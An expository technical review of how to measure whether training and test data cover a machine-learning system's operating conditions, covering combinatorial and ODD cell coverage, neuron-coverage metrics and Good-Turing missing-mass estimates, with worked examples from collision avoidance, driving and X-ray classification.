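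Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that one example per bin is too few, and suggest that future work calculate a minimum for each bin. If that minimum were 300, a single variable with 100 bins would need at least 30,000 examples, and far more if some bins were rare and the developer collected a representative sample.

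## Checking that every combination of conditions is covered

Data that include every condition separately may still lack important combinations of them, such as children X-rayed at the bedside. Engineers look for such gaps by listing the combinations of conditions in which the system should work and checking whether each occurs in the data at least once. Aviation guidance calls coverage of all these combinations completeness. The check does not measure the proportions in which combinations occur, so it supplements the comparison with a target distribution.

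### Turning an operational design domain into cells

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* divides an operational design domain into two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as an aircraft's altitude or a car's speed. The ontology describes how the parameters limit each other. For example, a car's smallest turning circle depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Experts can often state the ranges, but many of the relations are almost impossible to write down in advance, so the specification tends to be incomplete.

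To measure coverage, engineers divide each parameter's range into bins. A cell is one choice of bin for every parameter, and the number of cells is the product of the numbers of bins. If the pneumonia classifier has ten parameters with five bins each, there are 5^10 cells, or about 9.8 million. The 40,000 images from hospitals A and B could fill at most 0.4% of them, even if each fell in a different cell. An eleventh parameter with five bins would multiply the number of cells by five.

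Wider bins reduce the number of cells and raise coverage without new data. But a bin for "under 18" would count as filled if the data contained one teenager and no babies.

The same paper on defining operating conditions proposes a method that avoids bins. The method places a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition, combines the functions into a score between 0 and 1, and includes a new condition in the domain if its score exceeds a threshold. The resulting domain can have an irregular boundary, whereas the smallest convex shape around the data may include conditions that never occurred. However, a gap in the recordings becomes a gap in the domain, which is safe only if the system does not operate there.

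### Counting pairs instead of cells

Engineers can make the problem manageable by checking only combinations of a few parameters at a time. Parameters are called factors in this kind of testing, and a t-way combination gives the values of t of them. If D is the data set, D_t is the set of t-way combinations that occur in it, and U_t is the set of all possible ones, the t-way combinatorial coverage is

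CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where the bars mean "the number of items in".

Suppose X-rays vary in three factors with four values each: age (child, young adult, middle-aged, old), make of scanner (W, X, Y, Z) and severity of pneumonia (none, mild, moderate, severe). That gives 64 cells, one for each combination of the three factors' values. There are three ways to choose two of the factors, and each gives 16 pairs of values, for 48 pairs in total. Each image contains three pairs, so covering all 48 takes at least 16 images.

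Sixteen images are enough for 100% pairwise coverage. One such set has one image for each combination of age and scanner. If the values of each factor are numbered from 0 to 3, the severity in each image is the sum of its age and scanner numbers, minus 4 if the sum is 4 or more. This set still lacks 48 of the 64 combinations of age, scanner and severity. For instance, no image shows a child with severe pneumonia on scanner W.

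Set-difference coverage compares two data sets with each other instead of with every possible combination. For data sets T and S, it is the share of T's combinations that are missing from S:

SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|.

Suppose hospitals A and B together have every combination except those involving children, or 40 of the 48 pairs. Hospital C has patients of all ages and severities but only scanners W and X, so it has 32 pairs. Six of these are missing from A and B: children on each of the two scanners, and children at each of the four severities. SDCC(C, A and B) is therefore 6/32, or 19%. A and B have 14 pairs that C lacks, all involving scanners Y and Z, so SDCC(A and B, C) is 14/40, or 35%. Only the 19% measures combinations missing from the classifier's training data, which came from A and B. It would be 19% whether children made up 1% of C's patients or half of them.

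A stricter definition of coverage requires a minimum number of examples of each group, such as 50. *Chameleon* (2024), a study on generating images of under-represented groups, uses this definition and reports only the most general gaps. For hospitals A and B, it would report the single gap "children" instead of eight missing pairs and 16 empty cells.

### Why software testers settle for pairs or triples

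Most software failures depend on only one or two conditions, so testers can find many faults without trying every combination. A machine with 20 controls with ten settings each has 10^20 combinations, but fewer than 200 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argue in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that if every fault can be triggered by a combination of n or fewer parameters, testing all combinations of n parameters is as good as testing everything. This holds only if the program's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

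Testing every pair of conditions still misses some faults. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of faults, and they describe a fault in a medical device that appeared only when four conditions coincided. Kuhn (2012) reported that no fault in the available studies involved more than six parameters, and he considered pairwise testing insufficient. NIST, the American standards institute, says that testing all four-way to six-way combinations can provide very strong assurance. But larger combinations require many more tests. If each control has ten settings, covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, all triples at least 1,000, and all six-way combinations at least a million.

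This reasoning is weaker for machine learning. If a conventional program mishandles a pair of settings, it will usually fail whenever they occur together, so a single test can reveal the fault. A neural network, however, may classify one bedside image of a child correctly and another wrongly, so one test of that combination is not enough. Evidence from browsers and medical devices also cannot show that a neural network's errors depend on only a few conditions.

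### The rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues tested whether coverage is related to a neural network's errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotation angles.

The researchers described each image by four factors: the digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and a region numbered from 1 to 25. The regions came from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs the images from them. The researchers reduced those numbers to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 equal parts. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values never occurred in the upright images.

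| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Share of images uncovered | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 2% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 17% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 21% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | about 25% | 24% | 9% |
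| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 32% | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were clearly harder at every angle, so the method can pick out difficult test cases. But missing pairs explain very little of the fall in accuracy. The network scored 99% on upright digits and 44% at 45 degrees, a drop of 55 points. If the uncovered images had been as easy as the covered ones, accuracy at 45 degrees would still have been only 49%. At 90 degrees, the network got only 21% of the covered images right, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

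The overall coverage figures are harder to interpret. A developer would want to know what share of the rotated images' pairs was missing from the training data, but that share was 7% both at 15 degrees, where accuracy was 95%, and at 75 degrees, where accuracy was 20%. Only the opposite figure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell, possibly because rotation pushed the images into fewer of the autoencoder's regions. With only seven angles, including zero, anything else that grew steadily with rotation would have matched the fall in accuracy just as well.

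The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder region, the correlation disappeared, because rotation barely affects darkness or closed loops. An engineer who had listed only those simple factors would have found good coverage and no warning of the errors. Two of the factors, the digit and the closed loop, come from the correct label, so this version of the check works on labelled test data but not on the new, unlabelled images a model receives in use.

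In a second experiment, the researchers compared a network trained on images at 15 degrees with one trained on images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The wider training set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. But the second network had a third more training images and had already trained at one of the test angles, so the improvement can't be attributed to coverage alone.

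In a follow-up, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used six tabular data sets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They split the test records into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, and measured the share of training combinations missing from each group. This share differed between the groups in nearly every case. However, an accurate classifier makes few errors, and a small group contains fewer combinations, so it lacks more of the training ones regardless of which records it holds. The one near-zero difference came from a decision tree with 48% accuracy, whose two groups were almost equal in size. Group size could therefore account for much of the apparent link between coverage and errors.

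Missing combinations are also an uncertain guide to what data to collect next. When Cody and colleagues retrained their network only on uncovered rotated images, its accuracy did not improve, and mixing such images into a random sample made the results worse. Sampling more widely from the regions around the gaps helped. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Katragadda, Cody and colleagues used missing combinations to choose which records to label in six tabular data sets. Their best method, which also considered the model's uncertainty, came first in six trials, while a standard method that selects the records on which several models disagree came first in seven.

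### Covering a collision-avoidance system

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center tried to check every cell rather than only pairs of conditions. They studied VerticalCAS, the neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend, using the same 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters that they had compared with target distributions.

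Five variables describe an encounter: the altitude difference between the two aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins) and the network's previous advice (9 values). Multiplying these numbers gives 55,296,000 cells. The researchers reduced the number in three steps. The total of 152,832 in the table is a recalculation from their altitude formula, and the other totals are theirs.

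| Step | Cells left | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 55,296,000 | |
| Treat the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as one bin each | 192,000 | A choice about what to test |
| Remove altitude differences too large for a collision | 152,832 | Kinematics, if the other aircraft flies level |
| Remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically | 76,416 | A judgement that they are not critical |

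The altitude limit follows from how fast the aircraft can climb or descend. The study counts a vertical gap below 100 feet at the closest point as a near collision. If the other aircraft flies level, the gap can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, a near collision is therefore possible only if the present altitude difference is no more than

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

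The operational design domain ends at 1,500 feet. With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. From about 26 seconds upwards, the limit is beyond the edge of the domain and no longer excludes anything. If the other aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the gap could close twice as fast, and this would happen at about 13 seconds.

This is the only step that comes close to a proof, and it removes just a fifth of the remaining cells. The first step makes the largest reduction, 99.7%. The other aircraft flew level in these simulations, but real aircraft also climb and descend. The researchers left out the previous advice because it keeps the network's advice consistent over time and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. That is a reasonable way to limit a demonstration, but it does not show whether the network behaves correctly after each kind of advice. Restoring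 both variables under the same constraints would give 22 million cells, of which 1.97 million rows could fill at most 9%.

Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 150 feet below the other one and descending slowly, with 20 seconds left. The altitude limit includes this encounter because a climb could still bring the aircraft dangerously close. The last step excludes it, even though a mistaken instruction to climb would be dangerous. Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination seems too strong for this step.

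The simulated encounters covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%) and 2,001 of the final 76,416 (2.6%). The group had earlier checked one variable at a time, using slightly different ranges and bins, and found most bins filled, but that check did not show how few combinations occurred. The covered cells in the larger grid contained about 300 rows each on average, so the simulations had mostly repeated similar situations.

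The simulations were made for other purposes, so the list of 74,415 empty cells is the more useful output, because engineers can turn those cells into new simulations. They would first have to reduce a larger domain further, for example by merging rain type and rain intensity into one parameter, after checking that this doesn't hide a dangerous difference.

### Coverage on the road

Driving data are recordings of continuous traffic, so engineers have to divide them into scenarios before they can count anything. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of coverage. Type I measures whether the scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Type II measures whether they account for everything relevant in the recordings.

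For Type I, the researchers sort scenarios into categories, such as another car cutting in, and add tags, such as "truck present". Engineers want at least n scenarios for each pair of tag and category. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, the coverage is the average of min(n, N(L, C))/n over all pairs. Because each count is capped at n, extra examples of a common pair cannot compensate for a shortage of a rare one.

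They applied this to more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways, with ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% for n = 10, but the list of tags was limited. The tags described vehicle types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres, not weather or light.

Type II coverage was lower, with scenarios accounting for about 75% of the moments in the recordings. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted a category. de Gelder and colleagues note that adding one category, "no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%. A category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would also reach 100%, but it would record almost nothing about what happened. False detections can also raise Type II coverage, because a moment counts as covered even if the software has identified the wrong scenario.

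Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested whether coverage of the training data could predict how well a neural network plans a car's path. They trained the network on driving in Singapore and tested it in Boston. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead, and gave it a competence score:

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity).

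Coverage is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns, divided by a target number and capped at 1. Complexity, also between 0 and 1, depends on the variety of objects in the scene, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other road users.

The network made smaller errors in scenes with higher scores, but the correlations were only about −0.1, which explains about 1% of the variation in errors. Braat and colleagues point out that a network can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, for instance by correctly predicting that the car will stay stopped behind another vehicle. They also accept that the nine patterns may omit important features. None of the patterns includes the side of the road people drive on, which is the left in Singapore and the right in Boston. A Boston scene could therefore count as well covered even though all the traffic in the training data drives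 on the left.

### The same models on four data sets

Coverage can matter more than the size of a data set. *Conditional Collapse in Sign Language Production* (Hong and Košecká, 2026) reports this result from training the same kinds of model on four collections of sign language. The models turn written text into the movements of an animated signer. The study measured coverage without bins, using a separate language model to assess how closely the training sentences resembled the test sentences.

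To measure whether the signing matched the text, the researchers calculated how far the generated movement was from a human's signing of the same sentence, then divided that by its distance from a human's signing of a different sentence. A ratio of 1 means the output is no closer to the right sentence than to a random one. Two people sign the same sentence differently, so the researchers also calculated a ratio for humans.

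| Data set | Training examples | Similarity to the nearest training sentence | Models' ratio | Human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How2Sign, instructions on many subjects | 26,000 | 0.63 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.85 |
| CSL-Daily, everyday Chinese | 18,000 | 0.71 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.67 |
| Phoenix-2014T, German weather forecasts | 7,000 | 0.79 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.87 |
| ASL3DWord, single signs | 1,200 | | 0.73 | 0.75 |

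The largest data set, How2Sign, gave the worst results. The models produced movements almost unrelated to the text, and doubling the training set from 13,000 to 26,000 sentences made almost no difference. On the much smaller weather and single-sign collections, the models' ratios were as low as humans'.

The four collections also differ in language, subject and signers, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of coverage. Hong and Košecká strengthened the comparison with a test without a trained generator. For each test sentence, they found the most similar training sentence and used its human signing as the answer. On How2Sign, the ratio stayed at about 0.98 as the available sentences increased from 500 to 26,000. On the weather forecasts, it fell from 0.905 to 0.867 as the collection grew. Adding How2Sign sentences evidently did not bring the closest match any nearer to what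 the test required.

Good coverage was not enough for every model. An older design, Progressive Transformers, had a ratio of 0.9999 on the weather forecasts. In a stricter, frame-by-frame comparison, the newer models were also less accurate than human signers, except on the most frequently repeated sentences. Hong and Košecká conclude that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, although four data sets are weak evidence that it is necessary.

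### Exposure and correct behaviour

If a training set covers a combination of conditions, the model had at least one example of it but did not necessarily learn to handle it. If a test set covers the combination, someone ran the system under those conditions. Stefani and colleagues compare this with conventional software, where a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the code then produces a wrong internal state, and that state affects the output. Covering a combination meets only the first of these three requirements.

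Inputs within a cell can also differ in ways that matter to the model. Each VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet of altitude difference, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, and the network's advice may change within those ranges. Two images of children at the bedside may differ in dozens of ways that the engineers did not include as parameters. The system may also meet conditions outside the specified domain. De Gelder and colleagues call for research on how well an operational design domain covers the conditions a vehicle encounters.

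Even when an evaluator checks every output, one success per cell is very weak evidence, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 95%. By the rule of three, lowering that limit to 1% in each of the 76,416 VerticalCAS cells would take about 300 independent cases per cell without a failure, or about 23 million in total.

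## Coverage measured inside the neural network

Counting combinations of conditions requires a list of conditions, and a gap in the data can go unnoticed if it involves a feature missing from the list. Some researchers avoid the list by looking inside the trained network. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each combine the numbers from the previous layer into a single number called an activation. The researchers measure which activations a set of inputs produces, on the theory that inputs that exercise more of the network test it more thoroughly.

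### From lines of code to neurons

The idea comes from conventional software testing, where testers record which lines of a program their tests have run. If the tests run 80% of the lines, they cannot have revealed a fault in the other 20%, and the testers know which lines those are. Line coverage is nearly useless for a neural network because the computer performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. Testing a single X-ray could run every line, but the activations differ from one X-ray to the next.

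Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered if at least one input gives it an activation above a threshold t:

NC = (neurons that exceed t for at least one input) / (all neurons).

Suppose a network has four neurons. One image gives them activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and another gives 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. With t = 0.5, the two images cover three of the four neurons, or 75%. With t = 0.75, they cover only 50%.

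The choice of threshold matters just as much in real networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of 5,000 texts in several language models. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced the share of neurons covered from 100% to 83% in BERT, a Google model from 2018, and from 97% to 37% in Meta's Llama-2.

### Finer measures

DeepGauge, a set of measures that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the single threshold with the range of activations that each neuron produced on the training set. Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, compares the activations for one input with those for the training examples. One version estimates how likely those activations are, given the training set, and another measures their distance from the training activations. To turn these scores into a coverage measure, the researchers divide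 the range between a lower and an upper limit into bands and count the bands that contain at least one input's score.

| Measure | What counts as covered | What it takes from the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron that exceeds a fixed threshold | Nothing |
| K-multisection coverage (DeepGauge) | Each of k equal sections of a neuron's training range | Each neuron's lowest and highest activation |
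| Boundary coverage (DeepGauge) | Each end of a neuron's training range that some input goes beyond | Each neuron's lowest and highest activation |
| Strong activation coverage (DeepGauge) | A neuron that exceeds its training maximum | Each neuron's highest activation |
| Top-k coverage (DeepGauge) | A neuron that is among the k most active in its layer for some input | Nothing |
| Surprise coverage | Each band of surprise scores | The activations for the training examples |

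If a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10, test activations of 1.5, 1.7 and 8.2 cover two of its ten sections. An activation of 12 covers none of them, but it counts towards boundary and strong activation coverage.

All these scores describe the inputs run through the network, usually the test set. High k-multisection coverage means the test set covers most of the range that the training set produced. It does not show that the training set was large or varied enough.

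A developer can look for gaps in the training data by running images from hospital C through the classifier. If many of them push neurons outside their training ranges or get high surprise scores, hospitals A and B probably supplied few similar images. (The distance can also serve as a warning once the model is in use.) In-range activations and low surprise scores are much less informative. A training range depends only on a neuron's lowest and highest activations, so one odd image can widen it, and there may be large gaps between the training activations inside it. The network also learned its features from A and B, so if it never had to distinguish children from adults, a child's X-ray might produce ordinary activations.

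### Does higher coverage mean a better network?

Most experiments have tested coverage against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs. They attacked each one with three methods, added the successful adversarial examples to the training data and retrained, giving 100 models in total. They compared eight coverage measures with two measures of robustness. One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image must change before the model's answer can change.

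Neuron coverage was slightly higher in the less robust models. Dong and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. Only strong activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and only on the photographs.

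That comparison used the same test images for every model, so it cannot show whether a test set with higher coverage is better at finding faults in a particular model. The retraining results are more relevant to a developer. Examples that raised coverage more did not produce larger gains in robustness, and for top-k coverage on the photographs, they tended to produce smaller ones.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested more directly whether coverage can identify useful training data. They repeated and extended a 2020 experiment, using four image datasets. They rotated, blurred or otherwise altered training images and kept the altered images that the model misclassified. They then retrained models on the images that raised coverage and, separately, on images that did not. None of 11 measures of model quality differed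 significantly between the two groups of models. The lowest p-value was 0.079, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit.

Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), who modified a standard method for generating adversarial examples so that it favoured inputs with higher neuron coverage. The change made the method worse at producing adversarial examples. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, the 2020 study also found that raising coverage could produce less natural inputs, and that coverage sometimes correlated negatively with fault detection.

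The result was similar for a task closer to real use. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) set aside 5,000 photographs of crowds, altered them and collected those on which a person detector did much worse than on the originals. Retraining on these failures improved the detector's precision by 26% to 64% on average, depending on the type of alteration. They found no evidence that it helped to select only failures that also raised coverage. A developer can find such failures without measuring any activations.

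### Measuring the variety of the inputs

Adversarial examples poorly represent the mistakes a classifier makes on ordinary X-rays. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used natural images instead, with four data sets and five networks. Because many errors have the same cause, they grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults a test set revealed.

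Geometric diversity, a measure of how varied the images are, did correlate with faults. A separate, already trained network describes each image by a list of numerical features. If V is the table of features, with one row per image, the geometric diversity is

G = det(V Vᵀ),

where det is the determinant and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a G of 1. If the second image is (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, G falls to 0.36, and for two identical images it is 0.

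The calculation doesn't need labels or access to the model under test. However, G is always 0 if there are more images than features, which makes it awkward for a large training set. G also measures variety without accounting for the conditions of use, so a set of very different images of adults could score well even if it contained no children.

Input distribution coverage, from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), also works on the inputs. It compresses each input with a type of autoencoder and counts the combinations of the resulting numbers that occur in the test set. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. A developer could also apply it to training data, but an autoencoder trained only on adults' X-rays might assign values typical of an adult to a child's X-ray.

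### Neural Coverage

Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, returns to the network's activations but uses no thresholds or sections. Its designers objected that dividing activations into "covered" and "not covered" discards information, and that neurons in a layer work together. For a layer of m neurons, the score is

NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, a measure of how their activations vary together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The total for the network is the sum over all layers.

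Kim and colleagues show that extra tests can lower this score. Suppose two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score falls by more than a third, even though the larger test set includes every input in the smaller one and may test the network better.

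Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent such drops by ignoring any input that does not raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100, and +5 and −5 are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of image order by shuffling the same test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A developer comparing two test sets could therefore mistake a lucky order for better coverage. Ren and colleagues probably encountered the same problem in BERT, where adding 5,000 adversarial texts lowered the order-dependent version of the score from 0.672 to 0.655.

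Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. If the score is 3, the highest attainable value might be 3.1 or 300, and the score does not identify what is still untested. The developer could stop once the score levels off, but a plateau may only mean that the latest inputs resemble the earlier ones. A maximum is not enough by itself, though. Neuron coverage has one, and the 5,000 texts reached it in BERT at the lowest threshold, but this did not show that BERT was reliable.

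The sum over layers also mostly measures the last layer, which contributed more than 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined. They recommend reporting each layer separately, and suggest replacing the sum of covariances with a determinant, which better reflects the shape of the distribution. They acknowledge that this would not fix the other defects.

Their criticism of the original evaluation is also convincing. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that 10,000 different images should always score higher than 100 images copied many times with added noise, and judged coverage measures by whether they agreed. Kim and colleagues found that 100 well-chosen images could retain most of the full set's variety, as measured by the network's activations. In a further experiment, they tested the assumption that slightly altered images which leave the model's answers unchanged make a weaker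 test set. The altered images exposed 46 of 101 deliberately damaged networks, compared with 44 for the originals. That difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but it gives no support to the assumption that they were worse. (Kim and Yoo also helped devise surprise adequacy, a rival measure, although the arithmetic does not depend on who did it.)

### Attempts with language models

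Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on language models, including Llama-2, BERT and Google's T5. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, which may hide a strong response to a single word. They made two sets of alterations to 5,000 texts that the model had classified correctly. Alterations in the first set, such as writing "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer unchanged, while those in the second, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", changed it.

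Harmless and harmful alterations raised coverage by almost the same amount. In the models that generate text one token at a time, such as Llama-2, harmless alterations raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and harmful ones by 22.1. The average difference across all measures was about 0.3 points. Coverage therefore rose mostly because the text was new, whether or not the model got it wrong.

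The measures were better at detecting variety. In BERT, 2,500 texts from one category reached 40% boundary coverage. Doubling the number of texts from that category raised coverage to only 42%, while adding 2,500 from a second category raised it to 50%. The measures ranked such sets in the expected order in 30 of 33 cases. However, a developer who has category labels can count the categories directly. In another test, the measures ranked varied texts above altered copies of a few texts in 26 of 33 cases. That test relies on the same assumption about copies that Kim and colleagues criticised.

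Coverage helped somewhat in finding errors. Random alterations produced 1,589 adversarial texts in 10,000 attempts. A search that kept altering texts that had raised any of three coverage measures found 2,045, but a search using neuron coverage alone found only 1,604. The search using all three measures took about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues do not report how long the random search took, so it might have found as many errors if it had run for the same time.

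Activations may be more useful for judging single inputs than for scoring whole data sets. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a classifier using activations was 93.61% accurate at distinguishing ordinary requests from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Such a classifier requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders do not have for most leading commercial models.

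## Estimating how much the data have never shown

A developer can check data for missing combinations only after someone has listed the conditions, and a network's activations reflect only the features it has learned. Statisticians can estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. They count the kinds of case that occur exactly once in the data. If there are many such kinds, there are probably many others that haven't occurred yet.

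### Counting what occurs once

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind that never occurred in the data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate of it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

missing mass ≈ K₁ / n,

where n is the number of cases and K₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once.

Suppose a carmaker has recorded 50,000 events on the road, such as a car cutting in or a cyclist running a red light, and 400 kinds of event appear only once. The estimated share of future events that will be of a new kind is 400/50,000, or 0.8%, which is about one in 125. If users tolerate one failure in 10,000 events, and the car never fails on familiar kinds, it can fail on at most 1.25% of the new ones (0.0001/0.008). If it fails on 10% of them, its overall failure rate will be eight times the limit.

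The estimate works because each event can serve as a test of the other 49,999. If its kind doesn't occur among them, they would have left the carmaker unprepared for it. That is true only of the 400 events whose kind occurs once, so testing every event gives 400 surprises in 50,000 trials. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass after 49,999 events, so it is slightly too high for 50,000, but the average excess is never more than 1/n.

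The carmaker can also estimate the margin of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which means a typical error of 0.35 percentage points for 50,000 events. The standard error in this example is smaller, roughly √(K₁ + 2K₂)/n, where K₂ is the number of kinds that occur twice. With K₂ = 100, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 0.9%.

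The estimate is much less precise, relative to its size, when the missing mass is small. Suppose there is only one rare kind of event, with a probability of 1 in 50,000. If it never occurs in 50,000 events, the estimate is zero but the missing mass is 1 in 50,000. If it occurs once, the estimate is 1 in 50,000 but the missing mass is zero. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), every estimator has this kind of problem for some distributions. A carmaker whose true missing mass is 1 in 10,000 would expect about five kinds to occur once in 50,000 events, but could find one or ten.

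### What counts as a kind

The estimated missing mass depends on how the developer sorts cases into kinds. No two events are identical, so if only identical events count as the same kind, the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "another vehicle nearby" and "no other vehicle nearby", the estimate is zero. Ideally, the cases in a kind would be so alike that a model that handles one will handle the rest, but developers can seldom be sure of this with a neural network.

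*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses distances instead of kinds. A case counts as new if no earlier case lies within a chosen distance of it, and the estimate is the share of cases that are new. The developer doesn't need a list of kinds, but still has to choose how to measure distance and what cutoff to use. A larger cutoff gives a lower estimate.

The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If the carmaker counts video frames instead of events, one child chasing a ball might be counted 60 times. Almost no kind of event would then appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall close to zero even though the recordings were no more varied.

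The estimate is also valid only if future cases come from the same source as the data. The X-rays from hospitals A and B, which include no children, could give an estimate of zero, but if 5% of hospital C's patients are children, the missing mass there is at least 5%.

### How many kinds are missing

The missing mass doesn't show how many kinds are missing. The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate of the smallest plausible number in 1984:

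missing kinds ≥ K₁² / (2K₂).

With 400 kinds that occur once and 100 that occur twice, the formula gives 800 missing kinds. It is exact, on average, if all the rare kinds are equally common. Suppose each is expected to occur λ times in the data. By the Poisson distribution, K₁ is λ times the number of missing kinds, and K₂ is λ/2 times K₁. Here K₂ is a quarter of K₁, so λ is 0.5 and the number of missing kinds is 400/0.5, or 800. If some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, because the rarest kinds are hardly ever counted in K₁ or K₂.

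The difference matters a lot when the carmaker decides how much more to record. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a large share of the probability belongs to a huge number of very rare kinds. The table compares a case where the rare kinds are all equally rare with a heavy-tailed case where the number of kinds in the data grows with the square root of the number of events.

| After 50,000 events | Equally rare kinds | Heavy tail |
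|---|---|---|
| Kinds that occur once | 400 | 400 |
| Kinds that occur twice | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds that occur three times | 17 | 50 |
| Missing kinds | 800 | No limit |
| Missing mass | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Total events needed to reduce it to 0.01% | 490,000 | 320 million |

If all kinds of event are equally rare, each further 100,000 events cuts the missing mass by almost two thirds. With the heavy tail, the missing mass is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events, so reducing it 80-fold takes 6,400 times as much data. The carmaker could not tell which situation it was in by looking only at the kinds that occur once or twice.

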